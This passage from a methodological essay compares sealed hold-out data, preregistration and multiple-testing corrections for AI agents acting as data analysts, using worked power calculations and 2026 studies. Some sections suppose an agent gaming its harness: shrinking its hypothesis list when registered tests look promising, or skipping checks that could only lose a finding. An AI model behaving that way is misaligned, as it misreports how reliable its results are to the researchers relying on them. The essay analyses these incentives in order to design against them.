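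With the four restaurant chains from the previous section, the false positive rate is 18.5% if the agent picks the chain with the most striking change and tests it on the same data. Suppose instead that the agent uses the exploration data to pick a chain, with probabilities q₁ to q₄ that add up to 1, and tests it on the sealed data. The noise that made one chain stand out in the exploration data doesn't affect the sealed data, so the test gives a false positive 5% of the time whichever chain the agent picks. The overall rate is therefore 0.05 × (q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) = 0.05.

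Fafchamps and Labonne checked the family-wise error rate by simulation. It was 4.8% with 100 hypotheses, 99 of them true nulls, and 1.6% with 1,000 hypotheses, 900 of them true nulls. In the second case, most of the list can be real effects, which cannot produce false positives but still count towards the Bonferroni correction.

The guarantee covers only errors due to chance. If New Jersey's economy was already doing better than Pennsylvania's for an unrelated reason, both halves of the data contain that difference, and a regression that counts it as an effect of the minimum wage will pass the sealed test too. Fafchamps and Labonne say that splitting the data doesn't fix faulty code or unreliable data either. They think it helps somewhat with poorly specified models, though indirectly, because colleagues and referees can criticise the analysis before it is final.

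### Related units and time series

Step 3 requires the sealed data to be independent of everything that shaped the agent's list. The most common violation is splitting the data by the wrong unit.

Suppose a trial assigns a treatment by village and surveys 20 people in each. Outcomes within a village have a correlation of 0.1, one of the values in Fafchamps and Labonne's simulations. If a script mistakenly splits the data by person instead of by village, each part contains ten people from every village. For an outcome that the treatment does not affect, the estimates from the two parts then have a correlation of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or about 0.53, because both contain the same village-level noise.

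Suppose an agent tries 100 such outcomes, unrelated to each other, and keeps the one with the largest estimate, which has a z-score of about 2.5 in the exploration data. With a correct split, the expected z-score of that outcome in the sealed data is zero. With a split that divides villages, it is about 1.3, and a one-sided test at 0.05 gives a false positive about 35% of the time. This happens even if the standard errors account for clustering by village, because the agent chose the hypothesis using data from the same villages. Fafchamps and Labonne avoid this by keeping whole clusters on one side of the split, so the sealed part has half as many villages, each with all of its people.

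Time series have the same problem, since neighbouring days or quarters resemble each other. If a random split seals a Monday and a Wednesday but leaves the Tuesday between them for exploration, the agent has already seen much of what the sealed days contain. The usual solution is to seal everything after a chosen date. The p-values must then be valid given the past, so the test has to allow for any influence of earlier values on later ones.

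When data are split by date, conditions may also change between the search period and the sealed period. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, agents searched for better ways to combine professional forecasts of euro-area growth. They worked on data up to 2016, and the sealed period ran from 2017 to 2025. The simple average of the forecasts had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1.504 percentage points in the search period and 2.979 in the sealed period. Without the four quarters of 2020, the sealed figure falls to 1.120. A method that fails on the sealed data may therefore have fitted noise in the earlier data, or it may have worked until the pandemic.

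### Leaks through preparation, summaries and memory

Information from the sealed data can also leak before the agent begins. If a script prepares the full data set before splitting it, the sealed rows may affect what the agent sees. Suppose the script takes the 100 noise features from before and flips the sign of every feature that correlates negatively with the outcome across all rows. With an even split, the summed score then has an expected z-score of about 5.6 on the sealed half, even though the agent never used that half. Filling in missing values with the overall mean usually does far less damage. The safe rule is to compute every average, cut-off and variable selection on the exploration data, freeze the results, and apply them to the sealed rows.

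As one exception, Fafchamps and Labonne let researchers clean the full data set before the split if someone first removes the column that shows who received the treatment. This works well in a randomised experiment. If the treatment had no effect, the outcomes would have been the same whoever received it, so the missing column is independent of everything the researchers can see. It stops working if another column, such as a record of payments, reveals who received the treatment.

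Summary statistics for the full dataset can reveal the sealed half by subtraction. Suppose a codebook lists an average employment rise of 0.6 workers per restaurant across all 410 restaurants, and the agent finds a rise of 0.2 in its own 205. The rise in the sealed half must be 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. If the codebook gives averages by state, the agent can work out the sealed difference between New Jersey and Pennsylvania in the same way and choose its hypothesis to match. The researcher therefore has to check the documentation as well as the data files.

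Public data are harder to seal, because a language model may already have read the data set, the papers based on it and the discussion that followed. Fafchamps and Labonne excluded public data for human researchers, who could not credibly claim never to have seen a well-known government survey. The minimum-wage data come from a famous paper, so sealing half of the restaurants would not hide the published result from the model. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* raises the same worry about its own test, because the model may know how the euro-area economy developed after 2016 even though its workspace did not contain the figures.

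Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, measured a related effect. They asked three language models to label short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. When a text gave no occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the public figure's real one in 17% of cases, and never did so for invented names. The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, correctly answered that they could not tell. Replacing each name with a placeholder eliminated the effect.

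The remedy for labelling texts may also work for analysing a data set, though the tasks differ. A third party can remove names and dates and scramble the variable labels, which Fafchamps and Labonne recommend for confidential data, but an agent that does not know what its variables mean will form worse hypotheses. New, unpublished data are the better solution where they exist.

### Edits after unsealing

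Step 2 fails if the list can still change once the agent has seen a sealed result. If the agent may choose between two exclusion rules at that point, the false positive rate for a test at 0.05 can reach 10%. This is true even if both rules are defensible and the agent gives a good reason for its choice.

A script that crashes needs fixing. The researcher can find most errors in advance by running the frozen script on a copy of the exploration data. If it still fails on the sealed data, the harness can return the error message without any estimates, so the repair can't depend on the result. Any later change makes the test exploratory, and the report should label it that way.

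### Three sealed tests from 2026

The euro-area study is the simplest of the recent examples. Three independent runs of a coding agent produced 661 logged experiments in total. The researcher assembled the later data only after the search ended, so no barrier was needed. Each run's final method was then scored once on that data. The table shows each method's error divided by the error of the simple average of the forecasts, so a figure below 1 is an improvement.

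| Run | Experiments | Search period | Sealed period | p-value, sealed period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.177 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 0.852 |

All three methods beat the simple average in the search period, and two did so in the sealed period. The gains were much smaller in the sealed period. Run 2 cut the error by 49% in the search period and by 19% in the sealed period, while run 3 went from a gain of 19% to a loss of 9%. None of the sealed p-values is below 0.05, even before correcting for three tests. The test has little power with only 36 quarters, so the study reports the p-values as descriptive. The sealed results are a good reason to drop run 3's method, but they don't establish that the other two are better than the simple average.

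The log contains part of the explanation for the difference. According to the March 2026 version of *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, most of run 2's lasting gain came from a correction for recent forecast bias. Much of run 3's gain during the search came from blending two estimation methods, which later made its forecasts worse. Run 3 had also stayed closest to the assigned task, so how closely a run followed its instructions did not indicate which method would last.

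Ning and colleagues ran a larger search, in which an agent built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried to improve the prediction of material properties. They ran seven campaigns of about 100 attempts each, 701 in total, on ten tasks from Matbench, a public benchmark. In each campaign, the agent could change only one part of the pipeline: the input features, the prediction model, the way inputs were encoded, or the training data. The agent got its feedback from five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a model on four fifths of the exploration data and scores it on the remaining fifth. Ning and colleagues then froze the winning code from every campaign, recorded its hashes, and scored all the winners on the sealed data.

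In nine of the ten tasks, the candidate that cross-validation had picked, which could be the unmodified baseline, was also the best on the sealed data. Shuffling the candidates' labels at random would give 2.3 matches on average, and only 4 of the 2,880 possible shufflings would give nine or more. The exception was a task with only 128 test cases, the fewest among the six tasks that include crystal structure. There the agent's new features had cut the average error from 42.85 to 38.79 in cross-validation, but on the sealed data their error was 26.11, against 25.53 for the baseline.

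One of the campaign's results also did not hold up on the sealed data. New encodings for the tasks that include crystal structure had improved accuracy by 1.4% on average during the search, but they raised the error by 3.0% on the sealed data. Without the sealed data, that change would have gone into the final pipeline as a small success.

The 26.3% average improvement, one of the study's headline numbers, deserves less weight. Ning and colleagues saw from the sealed scores that the feature changes and the model changes helped on different tasks. They combined the two and scored the combination on the same sealed data, which raised the average improvement from 19.0% to 26.3%. The components were frozen and nobody tuned the combination, but the idea for it came from the sealed results, so they leave it out of their nine-in-ten figure. They also rescored the methods on Matbench's five official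 folds, but say that this is not a second independent test because four of the folds contain examples from the search.

Wang and Song's study of text labelling comes closest to the full procedure, although in it people analysed AI models rather than AI doing the analysis. The researchers grouped each public figure with up to four control names into one unit, so that related names never fell on both sides of the split. They explored 300 of these units, wrote down ten comparisons for each of the three models, archived a hash of the plan, and ran the 30 tests once on the other 695 units with a Holm correction. They report that the tests supported 29 of the 30 predictions.

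That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only ten of the tests found a significant effect. Another ten tested predictions that Claude Sonnet 5.5 would show no effect, all with adjusted p-values of 1.00, and the remaining nine concern Gemini 3.8 Flash on comparisons where its effects were at or near zero. Finding no effect supports a prediction of no effect only if the test would have detected an effect large enough to matter. Three of the ten significant results also depend on the same measurement. GPT-5.6 Luna's tendency to fill in occupations was 16.3 percentage points in the sealed data, and two safeguards each reduced it to zero, so each safeguard's effect is also 16.3 points.

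The one failure shows how a long list of tests makes each effect harder to confirm. When a job applicant with a thin profile had a celebrity's name, GPT-5.6 Luna rated the applicant's leadership 0.36 points higher in the exploration data and 0.15 points higher in the sealed data, on a ten-point scale. The sealed result had an adjusted p-value of 0.14. The Holm correction had multiplied the p-value by about 20, so the original was roughly 0.007. The effect would have passed if the list had included only the 11 effects that Wang and Song expected to find.

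Their main results give an estimate of 0.22 for the same effect, pooled from all 995 units. That estimate is probably too high because it includes the exploration data used to select this comparison, so the sealed estimate of 0.15 is more reliable.

### What preregistration adds

A sealed file protects data that already exist, but in an experiment on AI agents the researcher can always produce more by running the agents again, with a different prompt if the first results disappoint. Vaccaro (2026) addresses this problem in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, where the agents are the participants, not the analysts. She simulated anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull estimates towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis. Depending on the combination, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

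Her answer is a public, dated plan that fixes the details before data collection starts:

- the exact model version, settings and prompts, word for word;
- the treatment of refusals and malformed answers;
- the main outcome, the test and the decision rule;
- every model and prompt variant in any robustness check, with a commitment to report them all.

When a language model does part of the confirmatory test, such as sorting survey answers into categories, the frozen list has to include the model version and the prompt. Otherwise the same test on the same sealed data could give a different result next month.

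The plan may include stages. A researcher can register that they will add 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and replace easy questions with harder ones if it is above 90%. An AI analyst can likewise list in advance which test it will run if its preferred one turns out to be impossible.

Vaccaro also asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. This is her reply to the objection that someone could search widely and then register only the version that worked. She concedes that dishonest researchers can still lie, though a public record makes lying riskier. A valid test on sealed data does not need that disclosure, because the search before it cannot raise the false positive rate. Disclosure still matters for choices the seal does not cover, such as how many agents the researcher started and whether several of them sent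 lists to the same sealed data.

Other researchers had argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer limits how many versions a researcher tries. Unlike the restaurant survey, cheap experiments also let the researcher run the agents again once the plan is public and test the hypothesis on new data, so none of the old data has to be sealed.

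## Which design finds more real effects in the same data?

Both designs lose power. The split runs its final test on only part of the sample, and the charge-all design uses a stricter threshold. Which loses more depends on how many tests the harness charges for, how many hypotheses could be true, and how strong the effect is.

### One effect under both designs

Suppose a trial has 1,600 participants, half of them treated, and the treatment raises one outcome by 0.2 standard deviations and affects no others. The z-score for that outcome then has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. All tests are two-sided, and a Bonferroni correction holds the family-wise error rate at 5% for a family of tests that the researcher fixed in advance.

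These conditions favour the charge-all design. A rule like LORD, which has to set thresholds before the agent's stopping point is known, usually sets stricter ones than Bonferroni, and choosing tests adaptively can make the p-values invalid at any threshold.

If Bonferroni requires a z-score of c, the test detects the effect with probability Φ(4 − c), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. For 10 charged tests, the p-value threshold is 0.005, c is 2.81, and the power is Φ(1.19), or 88%.

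| Charged tests | Required z-score | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.81 | 88% |
| 100 | 3.48 | 70% |
| 200 | 3.66 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 4.56 | 29% |

Splitting the participants in half lowers the real effect's expected z-score to 4/√2, or 2.83, in each half. The agent examines 10 candidate outcomes in the exploration data and tests the three with the largest absolute z-scores on the sealed data. The real effect is among those three about 95% of the time. It must then pass a test at 0.05/3, which requires a z-score of 2.39 and has a probability of Φ(2.83 − 2.39), or 67%. The power of the whole procedure is 0.95 × 0.67, or 64%.

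If the harness charges only for the 10 candidates, the charge-all design has 88% power and the split design has 64%. But a strict harness also charges for the plots, tables and recodings along the way. The two designs have equal power after about 200 charged looks, and after 1,000 the charge-all design has 48% while the split still has 64%. Extra looks at the exploration data don't reduce the split's power unless they push false leads into the agent's top three.

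The number of tests charged can also vary by chance. GPT-6.1-Sol's counts on the shuffled restaurant data ranged from 12 to 1,252. In this trial, power would be 87% with 12 charged tests and 46% with 1,252.

The result changes if the agent has 1,000 genuine candidates, each a separate outcome that the treatment might have affected, and sends the best five to the sealed data. Among 999 outcomes that are pure noise, the fifth-largest z-score in the exploration data averages about 2.84, the same as the real effect's average. The real effect is therefore among the best five only half the time. It then passes the sealed test 60% of the time, so the split has a power of 30%, compared with 48% for charging all 1,000 tests. Changing the number of candidates sent does not help much. Power is 23% if the agent sends only the best candidate and 26% if it sends the best 50.

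Splitting the data finds more real effects when the AI analyst runs far more tests than it has distinct hypotheses, as when it tries hundreds of specifications for a few hypotheses. Charging every test finds more when the analyst searches a fixed list, where each test is of a new hypothesis.

The restaurant data are an extreme case of the first kind, with 26 specifications and a single hypothesis. Suppose the true effect has an expected z-score of 2.21, which corresponds to the reported p-value of 0.027. Correcting for all 26 specifications would detect it about 19% of the time. Holding out half of the restaurants and testing once on that half would detect it more often, but still only about 35% of the time.

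An expected z-score of 4 is also generous. Anderson and Magruder (2017), in *Split-Sample Strategies for Avoiding False Discoveries*, collected the main result from 61 papers on field experiments in economics and found a median t-statistic of 2.6. (In samples of this size, a t-statistic is practically the same as a z-score.) They consider even that figure too high, because journals favour significant results. With an expected z-score of 2.6, charging for 10 tests gives 42% power and the split gives 22%. The two designs have equal power at about 65 charged tests, instead of 200.

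### A better split

Anderson and Magruder studied the case that suits the split least, a fixed list of equally plausible hypotheses. They compared the split with a pre-analysis plan that tests every hypothesis on the list on the full data. In terms of power, this plan is a charge-all design that charges only for the listed tests.

The first comparison was with a balanced split, which explores half of the data and keeps every hypothesis with a t-statistic above 1.96 for testing on the other half. With 20 hypotheses and an expected t-statistic of 2.5, the plan had about 2.2 times the power of this split.

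Most of that gap was avoidable. The exploration data show the direction of each effect, so the confirmatory test can be one-sided, which raised the split's power by about 34% in the same example. Exploring 26% of the data and passing on every hypothesis with a t-statistic above 1 gave 39% more power than exploring half and requiring a t-statistic of 2. In simulations with 10 to 100 hypotheses, the best split explored only 15% of the data and passed on almost everything, with a t-statistic cut-off of about 0.2. On average, it reached roughly 90% of the full plan's power.

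The same method works about as well in the trial with 1,600 participants. If the agent explores 15% of the data, the real effect's expected z-score is 1.55 in the exploration data and 3.69 in the sealed data. With 10 candidates, its z-score in the exploration data clears the cut-off of 0.2 in the right direction 91% of the time. Eight or nine hypotheses usually reach the sealed data, where the real effect then passes a one-sided test 88% of the time. Overall power is 80%, compared with 88% for charging 10 tests on all the data. With 1,000 candidates, the method raises the split's power from 30% to 40%, still below the 48% for charging 1,000 tests on all the data.

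However, this version allows hardly any exploration. Anderson and Magruder acknowledge that researchers learn little from such a small exploration sample and screen out few hypotheses. In the example, the agent would have 240 participants to work with, which is often enough to guess the direction of an effect but a poor basis for thinking of new hypotheses or deciding how to measure an outcome.

### Hypotheses missing from the plan

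Fafchamps and Labonne's power comparison focuses on the hypotheses that a pre-analysis plan leaves out. They imagined 100 possible outcomes, only one of which the treatment affects. The plan covers 10 of them and includes the affected outcome with probability ψ. With a split sample, the researcher tests all 100 in half of the data and keeps those with a p-value below 0.05, about six on average, for testing in the other half.

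For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and 1,600 participants, the plan's power is 88% multiplied by ψ, the chance that the researcher lists the right outcome. The split's power is about 47%, which is higher than the plan's if ψ is below about one half. In Fafchamps and Labonne's simulations, the split overtook the plan at a sample size of 700 for ψ = 0.25, 1,500 for ψ = 0.50 and 2,300 for ψ = 0.75. The split's advantage came mostly from testing relevant hypotheses that the plan would have left out.

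This is good evidence for splitting the data instead of writing a short plan in advance, but it is less informative about the charge-all design. An agent that sees all the data can test all 100 outcomes, including those that nobody listed. Charging for all 100 would give 70% power in this example, compared with 47% for the split. The two designs have equal power in this example at just over 1,000 looks, so the split has more power only if the harness charges for more than about ten looks per outcome.

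An earlier version of the paper, Fafchamps and Labonne's *Using Split Samples to Improve Inference about Causal Effects* (2016), claims that splitting loses the least power when the number of tests is large. In the example with a z-score of 4, this is true in percentage points but not in relative terms. The split trails the charge-all design by 24 percentage points with 10 candidates and by 18 with 1,000, but it keeps 72% of that design's power with 10 candidates and 62% with 1,000.

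### Planned tests and a sealed search

A researcher does not have to choose one design for every hypothesis. Anderson and Magruder propose a hybrid:

1. Before anyone sees the data, the researcher registers the hypotheses that are most important or most likely to be true. These get a test on the full sample.
2. The researcher explores a random 35% of the data for anything else.
3. Hypotheses with a t-statistic above about 1.6 go to the remaining 65%, unless theory or common sense rules them out.
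4. The multiplicity correction covers the registered tests and the sealed tests together.

Across 2,112 simulated combinations of effect size, number of hypotheses and quality of the researcher's guesses, the hybrid beat a plan that listed every hypothesis somewhat more than half the time. In the more realistic combinations, with at least 50 hypotheses, modest effects and few likely candidates, it won 64% of the time, or 84% if a discovery among the favoured hypotheses counted double. These results assume that the researcher's guesses are right on average.

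The hybrid needs one more safeguard when an agent runs it. The registered tests use the full sample, including the exploration data, and their threshold depends on how many other hypotheses the agent submits for testing. An agent could therefore push the error rate above 5% by submitting fewer hypotheses whenever the registered tests look promising. The researcher can prevent this by dividing the 5% allowance beforehand, for example into 3% for the registered tests and 2% for the sealed ones.

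Anderson and Magruder then tried the hybrid on a real experiment. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel had evaluated a programme in Sierra Leone that gave villages grants of about $4,667 each and tried to make local decision-making more inclusive. Their 2012 paper tested 12 registered hypotheses. It found significant effects for the three about projects and economic welfare, but not for the nine about institutions and social attitudes.

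In the reanalysis, Anderson and Magruder widened the search to 207 hypotheses. They added 11 comparisons that used data from before the programme and tested whether each of the 23 effects varied with any of eight village characteristics, such as size. They repeated the hybrid with 500 random splits of the villages. They also tested all 207 hypotheses on the full data, then repeated those tests with a correction for 1,854 hypotheses that included every individual survey measure.

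| Analysis | Significant results, 5% family-wise error rate | Significant results, 5% FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Original 12 hypotheses | 3 | 3 |
| Original 12 plus sealed search (average) | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| All 207 on the full data | 8 | 10 |
| The same 207, corrected for 1,854 tests | 5 | 9 |

The family-wise column shows the same pattern as the worked example. Testing the fixed list of 207 on all the data finds more than the hybrid, but it finds slightly fewer when the correction covers 1,854 tests. Three of the results have t-statistics between 3.79 and 3.91, so they pass with 207 tests, where Bonferroni requires about 3.67, and fail with 1,854, where it requires about 4.20. The hybrid found each of them in only about a fifth of its random splits.

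One of the extra findings matters for the programme. Villages that took part had more public participation in local governance than before it began (t = 4.42), a comparison the original plan did not include. The hybrid would have found this effect in 66% of random splits while controlling the family-wise error rate, and in 88% while controlling the FDR. But the table counts statistically significant results, and nobody knows which of the 207 effects are real.

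Registering a good guess in advance also helped. The hybrid's average rose from 5.3 to 7.1 when the registered list included all 23 average effects and their variation with village size, an old idea in research on public goods.

A researcher can also preserve power by running fewer tests, without sealing off any data. *Highly Powered Analysis Plans* combines related outcomes into indices with data-dependent weights, and arranges the tests in a tree so that the strongest ones get more of the error allowance. Combining 100 outcomes into 10 indices lowers the required z-score from 3.48 to 2.81. This helps only if the treatment affects enough of the outcomes in an index to move the index itself.

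### Using both parts in the final test

Geneticists faced this choice when measuring hundreds of thousands of genetic markers in thousands of people was very expensive. They would measure every marker in some of the participants, pick the most promising markers, and measure only those in everyone else. The usual analysis treated the second stage as a replication, so the final test used only that stage's data. Skol and colleagues (2006) showed in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* that combining the data from both stages detects more real effects.

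The combined test needs a stricter threshold because the first-stage data helped pick the markers. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* describes the usual correction, which counts all 3,205 genes from the first stage, even though only a few reach the final test. *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* compared the two approaches on simulated arthritis data. The combined analysis found more significant markers near the major genes, despite its slightly stricter threshold.

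In the trial with 1,000 candidates, suppose the agent uses the first half of the data to pick the best 50. Testing those 50 on the second half alone requires correcting for only 50 hypotheses and gives an overall power of 26%. Testing them on both halves requires correcting for all 1,000, but it raises the expected z-score from 2.83 to 4 and the overall power to 46%. Charging all 1,000 tests on the full data is nearly the same procedure and has an overall power of 48%.

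The method works in genetics because researchers fix the list of markers before the study begins. When an agent invents hypotheses as it goes, there is no preset number of tests to correct for, so the final test has to exclude the exploration data.

### How much data to seal

Fafchamps and Labonne tried exploring 30%, 50% and 70% of the data and found that an even split worked best. Anderson and Magruder recommend exploring 15% for a plain search and 35% for the hybrid. They attribute the disagreement to the cut-off, because Fafchamps and Labonne never combined a small exploration sample with a lenient cut-off. The best fraction depends on how much the exploration has to narrow the set of hypotheses.

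The table shows the power for the effect with an expected z-score of 4, with two-sided sealed tests.

| Share explored | Best 3 of 10 candidates | Best 5 of 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 61% | 9% |
| 35% | 71% | 24% |
| 50% | 64% | 30% |
| 65% | 48% | 27% |

Picking three candidates out of 10 is easy enough that the agent can do it with 35% of the data and leave more for the final test. Picking five out of 1,000 is harder, and if the agent uses 15% of the data, its picks almost never include the real effect.

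A researcher can therefore calculate how much data the sealed tests need and leave the rest for exploration. For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the expected z-score must exceed the required one by 0.84. With three two-sided tests, the required z-score is 2.39, so the expected one must be about 3.24. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, that takes about 1,050 participants. A trial with 1,600 participants then has about 550, or 34%, left for exploration. If the agent needs more than that to find good hypotheses, the sample is too small for three sealed tests.

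Shortening the list of tests usually sacrifices less than moving the split. With a single one-sided test, the sealed data need only about 620 participants. Before the seal is broken, the agent can also write a second list to run only if every test on the first succeeds. The second list can use the full 5% again. If the first list contains a true null hypothesis, the second runs only after a false positive has occurred, so it cannot raise the family-wise error rate. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) shows that ordinary data splitting is inadmissible in general for the family-wise error rate, meaning that another valid method rejects at least as much and sometimes more.

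### When there is too little to split

Fafchamps and Labonne advise against splitting the data when an expensive treatment keeps the sample small. In their simulations, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power took up to 3,000 participants, and an effect of 0.1 took 10,000 or more. If the participants came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the 3,000 rose to about 5,000.

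For rare outcomes, statistical power depends more on the number of events than on the number of participants. Suppose a large trial with two equal arms records 20 cases of a side effect, and each case is three times as likely to occur in the treated arm. If the treatment had no effect, each case would be equally likely to fall in either arm, so a two-sided test at the 0.05 level is significant only if at least 15 of the 20 cases fall in the same arm. With the threefold difference, this happens about 62% of the time. If only 10 of the cases are in the sealed data, at least nine must fall in the same arm, and the power drops to 24%.

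If a study has 10 cases in total and five are in the sealed data, no result on the sealed data can be significant. Even if all five are in the treated arm, the two-sided p-value is 2 × 0.5⁵, or 0.0625. Adding more healthy participants would not change this. In such a study, it is better to register a short list of hypotheses in advance and test them on all the data.

### Data carving

Sealing part of the data offers some protection that Bonferroni does not when the analyst picks the wrong candidate. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a set of candidates in which one had an expected z-score of 4 and the others had an expected z-score of zero. Each time, they picked the candidate with the largest estimate and computed a Bonferroni-corrected 90% confidence interval for it. The interval contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only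 81% of the time when they had picked the wrong candidate. An interval from sealed data would contain it 90% of the time whether or not they had picked the right candidate.

Data carving keeps this protection but wastes less data. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, start from the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." They imagine scientists who test an effect only if its z-score is above 1 or below −1. Among the true null hypotheses that get tested, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 lowers that rate to 5%. The correction depends on the rule that led to the test and doesn't require counting the tests.

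The same idea works for a split data set. Suppose an agent has one hypothesis and sends it to the final test only if its z-score in the exploration half is above 2. Ordinary splitting then discards the exploration half. But the decision used only the fact that the z-score was above 2, so whether it was 2.1 or 3.9 is still unused evidence.

Carving tests the hypothesis on all the data and accounts for the exploration z-score having been above 2. If there is no effect, 5% of hypotheses that pass that threshold have a full-data z-score above 2.91, so 2.91 is the cut-off for a one-sided test. The real effect has an expected z-score of 2.83 in each half. Once the agent has selected the hypothesis, carving detects the effect 94% of the time, compared with 88% for a one-sided test on the sealed half alone.

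Carving helps more when little data is left for the final test. In one simulation in *Carving model-free inference* (2018), the fresh data was about a third the size of the sample used for selection. The carved confidence intervals were 22% to 38% shorter on average than those from the fresh data alone.

Carving requires knowing the selection rule exactly. To find the cut-off of 2.91, the researcher must know that the agent would have tested the hypothesis at any z-score above 2 and at none below. *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021) limits carving to cases where the selection event is known and mathematically tractable. An AI analyst provides no such rule. It may have chosen a hypothesis because of a plot, a failed regression and a remark in the codebook, and it might choose differently on a second run with the same data.

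In principle, the researcher could estimate the rule by running the agent on many simulated data sets and keeping the cases in which it picks the same hypothesis. If it does so once in 100 runs, collecting 1,000 such cases takes 100,000 runs. At the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid, that comes to $168,000, an expense ordinary splitting avoids because it does not need the rule.

### Splitting the values instead of the rows

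Some data sets, such as a table of 30 countries, have too few rows to divide. *Data fission* (2021) describes a way to split each value into two parts using random noise. Suppose a measurement X has a normal distribution with a known variance. The researcher draws noise Z with the same variance, gives the agent X + Z to explore, and seals X − Z. The two parts are independent, and each has an expected z-score 1/√2 times that of the original, as in an even split of the rows. Changing the amount of noise changes how much information goes to each part.

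As with ordinary splitting, the agent can explore its part freely. It also sees all 30 countries, though with noisier values, and the final test covers all 30.

Data thinning applies a similar idea to other distributions. If a hospital's daily admissions follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the researcher can assign each admission by coin toss to either the exploration count or the sealed count. The two counts are then independent.

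Both methods depend on the assumed distribution. If admissions vary more from day to day than the Poisson model allows, for example because of epidemics, the two counts rise and fall together. The exploration count then contains information about the sealed count, and the final test can give too many false positives.

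## Does charging every test discourage useful exploration?

The power comparison treats the agent's tests as fixed, but an agent that is charged for every test may choose different ones. It might drop redundant regressions, but it might also drop checks that would have led to a better analysis. Which tests it drops depends on how much it values each one and how the harness charges for them.

### When a look pays for itself

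An agent that maximises its expected reward takes another look only if it expects the look to add more reward than the charge takes away. *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (2026) proves a version of this rule for agents that answer questions about streaming video and can zoom in, recall earlier material or wait for more. If no tool raises accuracy by more than a cut-off proportional to the smallest tool charge, answering at once gives a higher average reward than using any tool.

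Much of an AI analyst's work produces no finding to report. The agent plots the outcome to find outliers, compares missing data between groups, tests a regression's assumptions and reruns the analysis with other controls. Charging for every test therefore leads the agent to drop these checks first, unless they make a later reward more likely.

Suppose an agent earns one point for a significant result from the correct model and nothing otherwise. It has a 0.5 chance of choosing the correct model, and running a diagnostic would raise that chance to 0.7. The correct model gives the effect an expected z-score of 4, as in the trial with 1,600 participants, and the wrong model never detects it.

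With a Bonferroni correction for 10 tests, the correct model has a power of 0.884, so a 0.5 chance of a correct model gives an expected reward of 0.5 × 0.884 = 0.442. Counting the diagnostic as an 11th test lowers the power to 0.877, but the diagnostic raises the chance of a correct model to 0.7, so the expected reward rises to 0.7 × 0.877 = 0.614. The diagnostic would make up for the lost power even if it raised that chance only to 0.504.

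The table compares this with a flat penalty of 0.01 points per look, which leaves the threshold at 0.05, and with LORD under Sargsyan's settings, assuming no earlier discoveries. The last column assumes the diagnostic takes 20 looks, such as one plot for each of 20 subgroups. The flat-penalty row excludes charges for the agent's other tests because they are the same in every column.

| Form of charge | Expected reward, no diagnostic | One look | Twenty looks |
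|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, starting from 10 tests | 0.442 | 0.614 | 0.563 |
| Flat penalty of 0.01 | 0.490 | 0.676 | 0.486 |
| LORD, no discoveries | 0.320 | 0.344 | 0.236 |

Under Bonferroni, the agent still has good reason to run all 20 looks because each extra test lowers power by less than the one before. Going from one test to two lowers it by 0.019, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only 0.0009. The flat penalty adds up to 0.20 points over 20 looks, slightly more than the diagnostic is worth. Under LORD, the same 20 looks leave the agent much worse off than choosing a model at random.

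LORD's charge is also uneven. Its first weight is almost five times its second, so running one diagnostic before the main test lowers the main test's power from 0.64 to 0.49. Something similar happens after every discovery, when the threshold is briefly higher. In Sargsyan's wine example, the failed test after the first discovery cut the threshold from 0.00247 to 0.00057, which lowers the power to detect an effect with an expected z-score of 4 from 0.83 to 0.71. The agent therefore has a reason to test a new hypothesis right after a discovery and leave checking that discovery for later.

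The Bonferroni correction can reduce power by more than the table shows. For an effect with an expected z-score of 2.6, going from 10 tests to 11 lowers power by about 0.012. If the agent is pursuing five real effects at once, the extra test makes all five harder to detect. But an agent that has already run 1,000 tests loses only about 0.0001 of power by running another, so the correction does little to discourage an agent from continuing a long search.

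### Checks that can only lose a finding

In the example, the agent earns a point only if its model is correct. On real data, the correct model is unknown, so the harness can reward only a significant result. An agent may then avoid checks even when it isn't charged for them.

Suppose the agent has a significant result, and an outlier check has a 30% chance of showing that the result depends on one unusual restaurant. If the agent would then have to withdraw the result, the check lowers its expected score by 0.3 points and earns it nothing. An additional charge of 0.01 adds little to this disincentive. Fa and Culjak describe the same problem among scientists under pressure to publish, for whom one more check is often worth less than getting on with the paper. They want every claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it, and point out that agents can make such attempts with very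 little effort. A charge on every test would offset that advantage.

These checks matter because current agents may make subtle inference errors even on well-defined tasks, according to *Fisher-R1* (2026), which trains agents to test hypotheses.

The split design gives the agent a better reason to look for some of these errors. A result that depends on one restaurant in the exploration data will usually fail on the sealed data, which does not contain that restaurant, so the agent benefits from finding that dependence before it uses a confirmatory test. But it gains nothing by finding a miscoded variable that creates the same false effect in both parts, because the sealed test would still confirm the effect.

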